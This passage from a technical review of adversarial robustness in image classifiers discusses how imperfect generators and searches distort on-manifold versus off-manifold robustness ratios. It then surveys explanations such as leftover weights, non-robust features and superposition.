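All these figures come from the September 2020 preprint. For the NeurIPS version, Lin and colleagues used an extended latent space, which makes real images easier to reproduce but also enlarges the set of images that count as on-manifold.

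### Detectors of generated images

A latent attack can change an image's true class, but not when the classifier is a detector that separates generated images from photographs, because every output of the generator belongs to the class "generated". *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks two such detectors through Stable Diffusion. The attack keeps the text prompt fixed and adjusts only the random noise from which the generator starts, until the detector classifies the output as real.

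For each of 1,000 prompts, they trained on six images that fooled a detector, restarting from new noise when an attempt failed. Many attempts succeeded within about ten gradient steps. They then retrained a detector based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and attacked it again using 100 ImageNet labels.

| Detector | Latent attack success | Average steps | Accuracy over eight generators |
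|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 44 | 79.2% |
| Retrained, final layer only | 57% | 63 | 84.1% |
| Retrained, small updates throughout | 25% | 161 | 94.6% |

Latent robustness and accuracy rose together across the three detectors, as Stutz and colleagues had also found. But three detectors is a small sample, and the two retrained ones also differ in how much of the network could change during retraining. The attack doesn't limit or minimise the change in the noise, so its success rate and number of steps are only indirect evidence about r_Z.

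Zhou and colleagues also retrained the CLIP detector on pixel perturbations instead. The best of nine versions reached 83.5% accuracy over the eight generators, 11 percentage points less than with latent changes. This compares the two kinds of example as training data. It doesn't measure how the retrained detectors respond to pixel attacks, so the gap between their r_in and r_unc remains unknown. The gain in accuracy also has limits, since the best detector recognised only 34% of the generated images in a varied collection from outside the laboratory.

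### A manifold inside the classifier

Other recent training methods use a manifold but measure robustness only against ordinary attacks. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Its manifold lies in the space of the classifier's features, the activations just before the final layer. During training, the attack can still change every pixel by up to a fixed limit, but a penalty applies when the features move away from those typical of the class.

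On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, adding the manifold penalty to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6%, and from 12.1% to 15.8% for the rarest classes. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The full method, which also spreads the classes evenly in feature space, reached 34.6% under AutoAttack. Much of the improvement therefore appears only when the parts are combined, which makes the penalty's effect hard to isolate.

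The penalty may not use a manifold at all. Xian and colleagues describe training a generator for each class by minimising the squared distance between its output for a random latent vector and the features of a random image. If the vector and image are drawn independently, the loss is lowest when the generator returns the average features of the class for every input. The penalty would then measure distance from a single point.

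Lin and colleagues found that latent training alone gives almost no protection against pixel attacks. Xian and colleagues' gain is consistent with this because their training images still contain pixel perturbations, most of which can point off the data manifold in input space. Their penalty changes which perturbations the network trains on but doesn't confine them to possible images.

In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) apply a related idea to classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, whose input is a set of points on an object's surface. They train the network to give consistent answers when an object rotates slightly and its points move by small random amounts. They also add measurements of local shape, such as curvature, to the input. Accuracy under several attacks rose by an average of 20.0 percentage points on one dataset and 8.8 on another, without adversarial training.

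Alonso and colleagues describe these changes as preserving the object's geometry, but moving individual points at random generally takes them off the surface. The training therefore includes both on-manifold changes and off-manifold noise, and either could account for some of the gain.

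## How an imperfect generator or search distorts the gap

The robustness ratios measured in trained networks depend on the classifier, the search for the shortest change, and the generator that stands in for the data. Errors in the search or the generator can make the ratios too high or too low.

| Source of error | Effect on the distances | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution search misses a closer output | r_in too large | Too high |
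| Unconstrained search misses a shorter change | r_unc too large | Too low |
| Generator can't produce some real images | r_in too large | Too high |
| Generator produces images that could not be real | r_in too small | Too low |
| Generator's surface has a slightly wrong direction | Either | Either |
| Classifier learned from real images, tester uses generated ones | Both may shrink | Either |
| Search counts correct changes of answer | r_in smaller than the distance to an error | Too low as a measure of errors |

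### Searches that miss the shortest change

A search returns a change that fools the classifier and is at least as long as the shortest such change. If the search finds an r_in that is *a* times the true value and an r_unc that is *b* times the true value, the measured ratio r_in/r_unc is *a*/*b* times the true ratio, so the errors cancel only if *a* equals *b*.

There are good reasons to expect *a* to be larger. As *AttackBench* explains, a search for the smallest change that alters the answer must both find such a change and shrink it, and the requirement to alter the answer provides no gradient to follow. The in-distribution search is harder still because it can change the image only through the generator. Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD for each unconstrained test but allowed up to 50,000 steps for the latent search. Even then, the result depended on where the search began.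 For generated digits, they got better results by starting from a latent vector found by optimisation than from the vector that had produced the image. A search that always found the nearest error would give the same result from both.

A search that minimises the latent change instead of the image change can produce a larger error. With the earlier generator that multiplies positive latent numbers by 10, such a search would make r_in, and therefore the ratio, five times too high.

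For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Fawzi and colleagues, the quotient of r_in and r_unc is 4.15. If the true r_in were half the value found, the quotient would be about 2.1, barely above the threshold of 2 that proves off-manifold sensitivity. The same calculation for all six networks shows how large an error in r_in would bring each quotient down to 2, assuming that r_unc is accurate:

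| Network | Measured quotient | Overestimate of r_in that reduces it to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, house numbers | 8.5 | 4.2 times |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| ResNet-101, house numbers | 2.2 | 1.1 times |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 10.4 times |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 14.8 times |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 4.15 | 2.1 times |

Overestimating r_in by 11% could explain ResNet-101's quotient, so that quotient is weak evidence by itself. An error in r_in alone is unlikely to explain the quotients of the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, although their very small r_unc values are a separate reason for doubt.

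Errors in r_unc can also distort comparisons between classifiers. If adversarial training makes a network's gradients less useful to an attack, the search will overestimate r_unc more for that network than for an ordinary one. That would exaggerate the quotient's fall from 30 to 4.

### Real images that the generator can't produce

At a given starting image, r_unc doesn't depend on the generator. Removing generator outputs can only raise r_in, and adding outputs can only lower it.

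Suppose the real data fill the horizontal line in the plane example, but the generator never produces anything between −4 and 0. The nearest generated point to (3, 0) with a different label is then (−4, 0) instead of the origin. This raises r_in from 3 to 7 and the ratio from 10 to about 23, although neither the classifier nor the real data have changed. A generator of house numbers that never produces a certain style of 7 would have a similar effect.

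Missing detail is harder to notice than a missing kind of image, and it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose real data also vary vertically, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the generator reproduces only the horizontal variation. Its outputs look nearly right because most of the variation is horizontal. With this generator, r_in at (3, 0) is 3 and the ratio is about 10. But the nearest point with a different label, (2.97, −0.30), is an ordinary real input, only 0.6 standard deviations below the line, so with the real data r_in is 0.30 and the ratio is 1. The classifier's large weight on the vertical coordinate might be correct if that coordinate helps determine the true class.

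In photographs, the missing vertical variation could be fine texture, sharp edges or camera noise. The low estimates of the data's dimension don't rule this out, since methods that compare neighbouring images can miss variation much smaller than the distances between those images. The losses can also be larger than adversarial perturbations. In tests by Shaar and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone typically changed each colour value of a photograph by about 13/255, more than the usual CIFAR-10 attack limit of 8/255. If a generator loses that much of a real photograph, we can't reliably use its range to tell whether a smaller change is off-manifold.

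The ratio is also sensitive to the direction of the generator's surface. Suppose the generator produces a line that slopes downwards by 1 in 20, an error of less than 3 degrees. That line is more nearly parallel to the classifier's decision boundary, which slopes downwards by 1 in 10, and the ratio doubles to about 20. If the generator's line slopes upwards by 1 in 10 instead, the ratio falls to about 5. The ratio is large when the gradient is almost perpendicular to the data, and an error of a few degrees then changes it greatly.

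### Artefacts that count as in-distribution

*Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) defines an artefact as the difference between a generated image and its projection onto the manifold of real data. Artefacts lower r_in because r_in is defined over all generator outputs. If the generator in the plane example occasionally produces the point (2, −0.25), the artefact is the vertical part, −0.25. The classifier labels this point negative, and it is 1.03 from (3, 0), so the ratio falls from 10 to about 3.5. If the generator could produce every input, the ratio would be 1.

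A search for inputs that change the classifier's answer is likely to find such points even if they are rare, since the classifier never learned how to classify them. Some artefacts are visible, as in the latent-space tests on faces, but others may be invisible. *Beyond Artifacts* (2025), which trains a detector of generated images, deliberately produces these invisible artefacts by adding Gaussian noise to randomly chosen latent coordinates of a variational autoencoder. The decoded images still look realistic but deviate slightly from the real manifold in several directions. Looking at generated images is therefore not enough to establish that they are on the manifold.

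The same generator can fail to produce some images and also introduce artefacts, and the effects of these two errors on the ratio can partly cancel. A plausible ratio is therefore not evidence that the generator is accurate.

### Generated images and a classifier trained on real ones

Fawzi and colleagues measured distances on generated images, which may lie closer to a decision boundary than real ones. That would lower both r_in and r_unc. Generated images may also have unfamiliar texture that makes the classifier easier to fool with unconstrained changes, which would make the ratio of r_in to r_unc higher than it is for real images. Theorem 4's upper bound on average robustness allows for an approximate generator, but the theorem doesn't correct the ratio.

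Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by also training on generated images, so their results describe classifiers trained on generated images. A network trained on photographs may have learned to use texture that BigGAN doesn't produce, so its ratio could differ.

### Does the changed image keep its class?

Both r_in and r_unc include cases where the classifier is right to change its answer, so both can be smaller than the distance to an error. Unconstrained changes to the input are usually too small to alter the true class, so including these cases mainly lowers r_in and tends to make the ratio lower than it would be if only errors counted.

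Class-conditional generators are meant to keep the true class fixed, but they sometimes produce outputs of the wrong class, and a search favours those failures. Suppose that 2% of a generator's outputs show the wrong class, and that the classifier mislabels about 1% of the correct outputs. The classifier then disagrees with the intended class on about 3% of outputs, and two thirds of these disagreements are due to generator failures. A check of random outputs would find that about 98% show the intended class, but most of the apparent classifier errors that a search finds could still be spurious.

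*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this happens. The attack starts from a random latent vector instead of a given image. It searches for a nearby latent vector whose generated image the target classifier gets wrong, while a separate classifier, trained with the generator, still recognises the intended class. Five online workers then labelled each image or marked it as belonging to no class, and the majority vote decided the result. To test this labelling method, workers also labelled ordinary handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

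Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit against each of two classifiers with certified robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the supposed errors on 1s were not valid. They also made images that adversarially trained classifiers would give a chosen wrong label. People saw the intended class in 85.2% of these images overall for handwritten digits, 84.2% for house numbers and 91.1% for faces labelled female or male.

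In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that when the classifier and generator disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They prove that for a random linear function, the upper bound on the average change per output rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A classifier has many inputs and few outputs, while a generator has few inputs and many outputs, so a small latent change should affect the classifier more than the generator. The proof assumes that the function's weights are independent, and they only conjecture that the result extends to nonlinear networks. The result for the digit 1 shows that the generator can still be wrong in many cases.

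People can recognise an image's class and still notice that it isn't real. When Song and colleagues paired each adversarial image with a real digit, workers picked out the adversarial one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out images with pixel perturbations large enough to fool the classifiers about as often 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated images were more convincing than the heavily perturbed ones, but workers could still often tell them from real digits. Song and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 because its labels are harder for workers to judge, so these rates don't apply directly to that dataset, where Fawzi and colleagues found the largest ratios.

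### Do the changed images look real?

The *SCOOTER* study (2025) measured the realism of images from six attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using ratings from 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each participant rated 50 real images and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers excluded anyone who failed at least two of six attention checks.

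| Attack | Type | Participants | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

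The researchers used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference between two sets of ratings doesn't prove that they are alike. An attack would pass if the data showed that the two mean ratings differed by less than 0.2. All six attacks failed, and even for AdvPP the difference was 1.1.

Automated measures were a poor substitute for human ratings. A score combining eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool best, although people rated its images lowest. GPT-4o, a 2024 AI model, rated only 29% of the AdvPP images negatively.

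Only the three diffusion attacks are relevant to r_in. Their results suggest that using a modern image model doesn't guarantee that an altered image stays within the distribution of real ones. Counting images outside that distribution would make the estimate of r_in too small. But the attacks were designed to fool a robust classifier, not to find the smallest change, so a search for r_in might produce subtler images. Participants in the study also judged only whether images looked modified, not what the images showed, so the study doesn't measure how often the attacks changed an image's class.

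### Separating search errors from generator errors

Using data whose manifold is known by construction removes the generator error. Stutz and colleagues used synthetic letters, for which the drawing program is an exact generator, and also trained a generator on the same letters. On-manifold adversarial examples from the exact generator were clear shifts, rotations and other valid transformations. Those from the trained generator showed less pronounced changes, often to boldness or small details, and at least one, an irregular "A", was not strictly on the manifold. Measuring the ratio with both generators would show how much of it comes from generator error. However, simple letters lack the fine texture that a generator of photographs is likely to lose.

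For real data, one model of the manifold can be checked against another. On handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues used a trained generator to find on-manifold adversarial examples, then measured their distance from a surface through neighbouring real images. These 667 examples were clearly closer to that surface than 3,837 ordinary adversarial examples. Repeating the whole measurement with several generators also helps, because a ratio that varies widely between them can't be a property of the classifier alone. Agreement between generators is weaker evidence, since they may all lose the same detail.

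Testers can check a search separately by running it on images that the generator made. The true distance is zero, so any remaining distance is search error. In this test, Zhang and colleagues' search from random starting points did badly on ImageNet10. For real images, the remaining distance combines search error and generator error, and comparing the two results roughly indicates the size of each.

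Restarts help to show whether a search has settled. Stutz and colleagues used five random starts for each attack. If the shortest distance found is still falling at the last restart, the true value is probably lower. Another check uses the inequality r_unc ≤ r_in. If the measured r_in is below the measured r_unc for any image, the unconstrained search has failed on that image. The measured r_in can pass this check and still be too large.

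The direct check described earlier, which finds the generator output nearest to an unconstrained adversarial example, can also correct an overestimated r_in. If the classifier classifies that output differently from the starting image, the distance between the two is a new upper bound on r_in, and it brings the measured ratio for the starting image down to 2 or less.

### A procedure for the comparison

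1. Choose one norm for both input-space distances, and decide whether any change of answer counts or only errors that keep the true class. Set a limit on how improbable a latent vector may be.
2. Train at least two generators on the data of interest. Prepare a second dataset with a known manifold, and train a generator on that too.
3. Measure how closely each generator can reproduce real images that it did not see in training. Run the same search on generated images to estimate the search error.
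4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on real and generated images. If they differ greatly, train another classifier on generated images and measure both.
5. For each starting image, run several unconstrained attacks with restarts and keep the shortest successful change as r_unc.
6. Search for r_in by minimising the distance between images. Start from the image's own latent vector, from random ones and from the generator output nearest to the unconstrained adversarial example. Keep the closest output that changes the answer.
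7. Search separately for r_Z. Every latent vector found in steps 6 and 7 gives an upper bound on both r_in and r_Z, so use all of them for both.
8. Wherever r_in is below r_unc, replace r_unc with r_in and strengthen the unconstrained attack for all images.
9. Show the changed images to people, mixed with unchanged ones. Ask what each image shows and, separately, whether it looks real. Recalculate the distances without the images that fail, searching again where necessary.
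10. Divide r_in by r_unc for each image before averaging anything. Report the whole distribution for each generator, the share of ratios above 2, and how large an overestimate of r_in would bring each of those down to 2.

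## Why classifiers respond to off-manifold directions

If a large robustness ratio remains after these checks, the classifier responds to directions in which the generator's outputs don't vary. Real data may not vary in such a direction at all (a zero-variance direction), or may vary in it slightly (a low-variance direction). The classifier can improve its accuracy on the data by responding to a low-variance direction, but not to a zero-variance one. Researchers disagree about which kind causes adversarial examples, and about whether training creates the response or only fails to remove it.

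### Weights that training never changes

Training may not remove all the randomness in a network's initial weights. When all the data lie in a flat subspace, this follows in four steps.

1. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the input x by its weight vector w and uses only the result, w·x.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is therefore x times a single number.
3. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of training inputs to w.
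4. Every training input lies in the subspace, so every sum of their multiples does too. The part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its initial value.

Suppose a classifier for the line example has the score a·x1 + b·x2, with random starting weights a = 0.1 and b = 1. Its initial robustness ratio is √(1 + (b/a)²), or about 10. Because x2 is zero in every training input, b stays at 1 throughout training, whatever happens to a.

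Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that these leftover weights can make a network fragile. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Only the hidden layer learns. At any data point, the off-manifold part of the score's gradient very probably has a length of at least

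√(½ · q · (m − d)/m),

where q is the share of hidden neurons that are active at that point. The upper limit is twice as large. For m = 3,072, d = 20 and half of the neurons active, the length is between 0.5 and 1.

The fraction (m − d)/m is already 0.99 in this case, so a wider gap between d and m would barely increase the gradient. However, if each input coordinate has a size of about 1, the input's length grows as √m, so a perturbation of fixed length becomes a smaller fraction of the input as m grows.

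A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will change the classifier's answer, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a perturbation exists. The same direction, perpendicular to the data, works for every data point, and only the required length varies. But the guarantee is weak for realistic sizes. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, the proof allows at most eight hidden neurons, a restriction they attribute to their method. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output towards the other answer, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the score, while the input's length is about 55.

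The same argument suggests two remedies. One is to use smaller initial weights, which leave a smaller off-manifold part after training. The other is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually removes that part. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common settings for image classifiers, about 2% of it would remain after 78,000 steps.

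Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network, using handwritten digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. They attacked 200 points with PGD in three ways: within the data subspace, perpendicular to it and without restriction. With smaller initial weights, the perturbations needed to change the network's answer were longer in the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks (so r_unc rose) but almost unchanged within the subspace.

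It is less clear whether leftover weights matter in ordinary image classifiers. A typical first-layer filter in a convolutional network has 27 weights, covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Small patches of photographs vary at least slightly in all 27 directions, so training changes every part of the filter. Leftover weights also can't easily explain the largest ratios. A random linear classifier's ratio starts near the chance baseline of √(m/d) and falls as training enlarges the useful weights. The two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of Fawzi and colleagues had ratios well above that baseline, although those figures are uncertain.

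### Offsets between clusters

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights lose their influence if training continues long enough. Even after a network classifies all its training data correctly, larger weights reduce the usual loss, so the learned part keeps growing while the leftover part stays fixed. In the line example, the ratio falls from 10 to 1.005 as a rises from 0.1 to 10. Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights matter in practice, because training always stops, but deny that these weights are the main cause.

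In one model, the data form several clusters. Each cluster lies on a flat d-dimensional surface, shifted by a random offset in the full m-dimensional space. Inputs within a cluster don't vary along its offset, but the offsets differ between clusters, so they help to predict the class. At the end of training, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, which includes the offsets. To change the prediction, an attacker can add the offsets of one class to an input and subtract those of the other.

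For a two-layer network trained to convergence, they proved that such an attack needs an l2 length of at most about d/(c·τ·√(k(m − d))), where k is the number of clusters, c is the smaller class's share of them, and τ is the standard deviation of the offset in each coordinate. If τ stays the same, quadrupling m − d halves this bound. But the theorem's assumptions require τ to shrink as m grows, so the l2 bound eventually levels off. The l-infinity bound keeps falling towards zero, because the attack can spread its length over more coordinates.

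When m is large, this theorem's l2 bounds for attacks along and perpendicular to the data are of similar size, so it doesn't explain why r_in should be 20 or 30 times r_unc in l2. The true distances could still differ greatly, because both bounds are upper bounds.

Haldar and colleagues then widened the gap without adding information by putting a border of identical grey pixels around images of handwritten digits, in one case enlarging them from 784 pixels to 1,156. Networks became easier to fool as the border grew, and the l2 perturbation needed to fool them eventually levelled off, as the theorem predicts. On simulated data, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly.

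They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions. The number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 21 to 23. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks fell as resolution increased. A larger input doesn't automatically reduce robustness, since duplicating pixels leaves the best achievable l-infinity robustness unchanged. But a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the picture at high resolution, so the networks may have learned finer and more fragile patterns. The border experiment avoids this problem because the digits stay the same size.

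### Faint but useful features

The offsets in this model carry information about the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that classifiers are vulnerable because they use real patterns that people can't see. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that is equally predictive.

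The line example can include such a pattern. Suppose half of the inputs belong to the positive class and half to the negative class. As before, x1 has a standard deviation of 3, but its sign now matches the true class for only 90% of inputs. The second coordinate, x2, is 0.1 for every input in the positive class and −0.1 for every input in the negative class. A classifier that uses only the sign of x1 is wrong on 10% of inputs, while one that uses the sign of x1 + 100·x2 is wrong on about one in 10,000.

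Suppose that a generator smooths x2 away and produces only points of the form (3z, 0). At (3, 0), r_in is 3 and r_unc is 0.03, a ratio of 100. The large weight on x2 looks like a useless response to an off-manifold direction only because the generator has removed the variation in x2. In the real data, an input at (3, 0.1) has an r_unc of 0.13. The nearest real input with a different answer is (3, −0.1), which is 0.2 away, so the ratio is about 1.5. The classifier is right to change its answer there, because (3, −0.1) is a negative input.

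Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the classes written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the class is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. In the example, the averages are 0.64 for x1 and 1 for x2. If the attacker can move each input by 0.2, the averages fall to 0.57 and −1, so x2 is more useful than x1 but not robustly useful.

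To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then gave the image that label in the training set. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled as a cat. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless did well on unmodified, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must contain information that is useful for classifying real images.

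Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The new network reached 62.0% accuracy when the wrong labels were random and 33.4% when each class always received the label of the next class, compared with 10% for guessing. The second test is harder because the visible contents of the training pictures are consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would get nearly every test image wrong.

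In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way had 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 still appeared to use non-robust features, so the method had not removed them all.

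Neither experiment shows that every adversarial example uses a real feature. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing. In Crawford and colleagues' version of this test, accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have other causes.

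### When training stops too early

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to incomplete training in low-variance directions that help separate the classes. If the classes overlap in the directions where the data vary most, the best classifier has to use the low-variance ones. Gradient descent learns slowly in these directions, because a weight's updates are proportional to the size of the input it multiplies. Training then stops before it converges, which leaves the decision boundary closer to the data than it needs to be.

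In the modified line example, the best boundary is the horizontal axis, which makes no errors and is 0.1 from every input. The variance of x2 is 900 times smaller than that of x1, so gradient descent needs roughly a thousand times as many steps to learn the weight on x2 fully. If training stops at the score x1 + 10·x2, the classifier gets (−2, 0.1) wrong. It gets (−0.5, 0.1) right, but the boundary is only 0.05 from that point. Further training would improve both accuracy and the smallest distance to the boundary, whereas in Ilyas and colleagues' account, avoiding non-robust features usually lowers accuracy.

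Real images are closer to this low-variance case than to a perfectly flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller than that of the first 216. A network can learn something from these smaller directions, but the signal is weak and the network may not learn it well.

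### Separating features from flaws

To measure how many adversarial examples use real features, Crawford and colleagues propose training four copies of the attacked network, each from different random starting weights. The copies should learn the same features of the data as the attacked network, but not its quirks. If a perturbation also changes the copies' predictions, it has probably altered a feature. If it changes only the attacked network's prediction, Crawford and colleagues call it an adversarial bug.

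The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the four copies' average output probabilities before and after the perturbation, divided by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class would, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with a score below 0.10. Sharpness-aware training favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly.

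| l-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Bugs are common under weak attacks, but features dominate as the attack gets stronger. Since r_unc depends on the shortest successful change, the first rows are the most relevant to the robustness ratio. They suggest that bugs determine r_unc for many images in an ordinary network, but the share depends on the threshold. At 1/255, only 23.1% of the successful examples scored below 0.01.

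Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of bugs without making the features harder to change. The average l2 perturbation needed to alter features was 0.38 with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, but 1.61 with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against both kinds of attack. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, bugs make up a large share of the adversarially trained classifier's failures, but it has far fewer failures in total.

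Crawford and colleagues found further support for the distinction when they applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those designed not to fool the copies kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

The score doesn't show whether a perturbation is off-manifold. A bug could be an isolated mistake on a realistic image, and four copies with the same design could share a flaw unrelated to the data. But the score does help test whether leftover initial weights explain the response to off-manifold directions. These weights differ between copies, so attacks that exploit them should look like bugs, while attacks that exploit offsets between clusters should also fool the copies, because those offsets are a property of the data.

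### Regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the shape of the region a network assigns to each class. A class's region contains every input to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability. They sample each region with their search, which starts from random static.

They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio. This is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If the variance is equal in n directions and zero in the rest, the participation ratio is n.

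| Network | Input values | Region for one class | Real images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so each of its regions contains the images that closely match a particular text. The region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

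Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region that extends in almost every direction must pass close to almost every image. In a simple model where the region is an ellipsoid, its average squared distance from a random point is (m − d)/6 plus a term that depends on its size. Each of the m − d directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

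They tested the idea on 18 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension that were further from random static. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had participation ratios of about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognisable. In one with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and no samples were recognisable.

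These results establish a correlation, but the method partly creates it, because the measured dimension is itself partly a measure of robustness. Random static has a participation ratio close to m. A fragile network classifies static confidently after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure static and their participation ratio stays near m. A robust network needs a larger change, which can lower the ratio.

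The participation ratio also isn't the region's true dimension, which is m in every network, including a perfectly robust one. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an input has a probability above 90%, so do all inputs close enough to it. The set of images that people would call a cat also has all m dimensions, because people tolerate a little noise. High dimension alone doesn't explain why the distances are so short either. The ellipsoid model reduces the distance only from about 22 to 7, whereas Crawford and colleagues altered an ordinary network's features with an average change of 0.38.

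*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) examines the directions around real images instead of starting from static. In a comparison of two ResNet-50 networks, it finds that the number of adversarial dimensions around an image rises much more steeply with the distance to the decision boundary after ordinary training than after adversarial training. This supports the link between robustness and dimension without the bias of a random starting image, but it doesn't explain how training produces the difference between the networks.

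### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition is a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target.

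They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only how robust training affects superposition. A second network could reconstruct the hidden activations of robust versions more accurately than those of standard versions, which they take as indirect evidence of less superposition. Nobody has yet changed superposition in a large network and measured the effect on robustness.

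Superposition could explain why a network responds to combinations of features that real data never contain. It could also explain why a network learns something useful from training on perturbations, because each perturbation would activate real features in an unusual combination. It is therefore compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' results.

### Robust training and readable gradients

If responses to off-manifold directions are mostly useless, training should be able to remove them without losing much accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues argue that penalising the squared length of the gradient should have this effect. Shrinking the tangent part of the gradient makes the classes harder to separate, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not if the data never vary in those directions. In a linear classifier, weight decay removes the off-manifold part completely.

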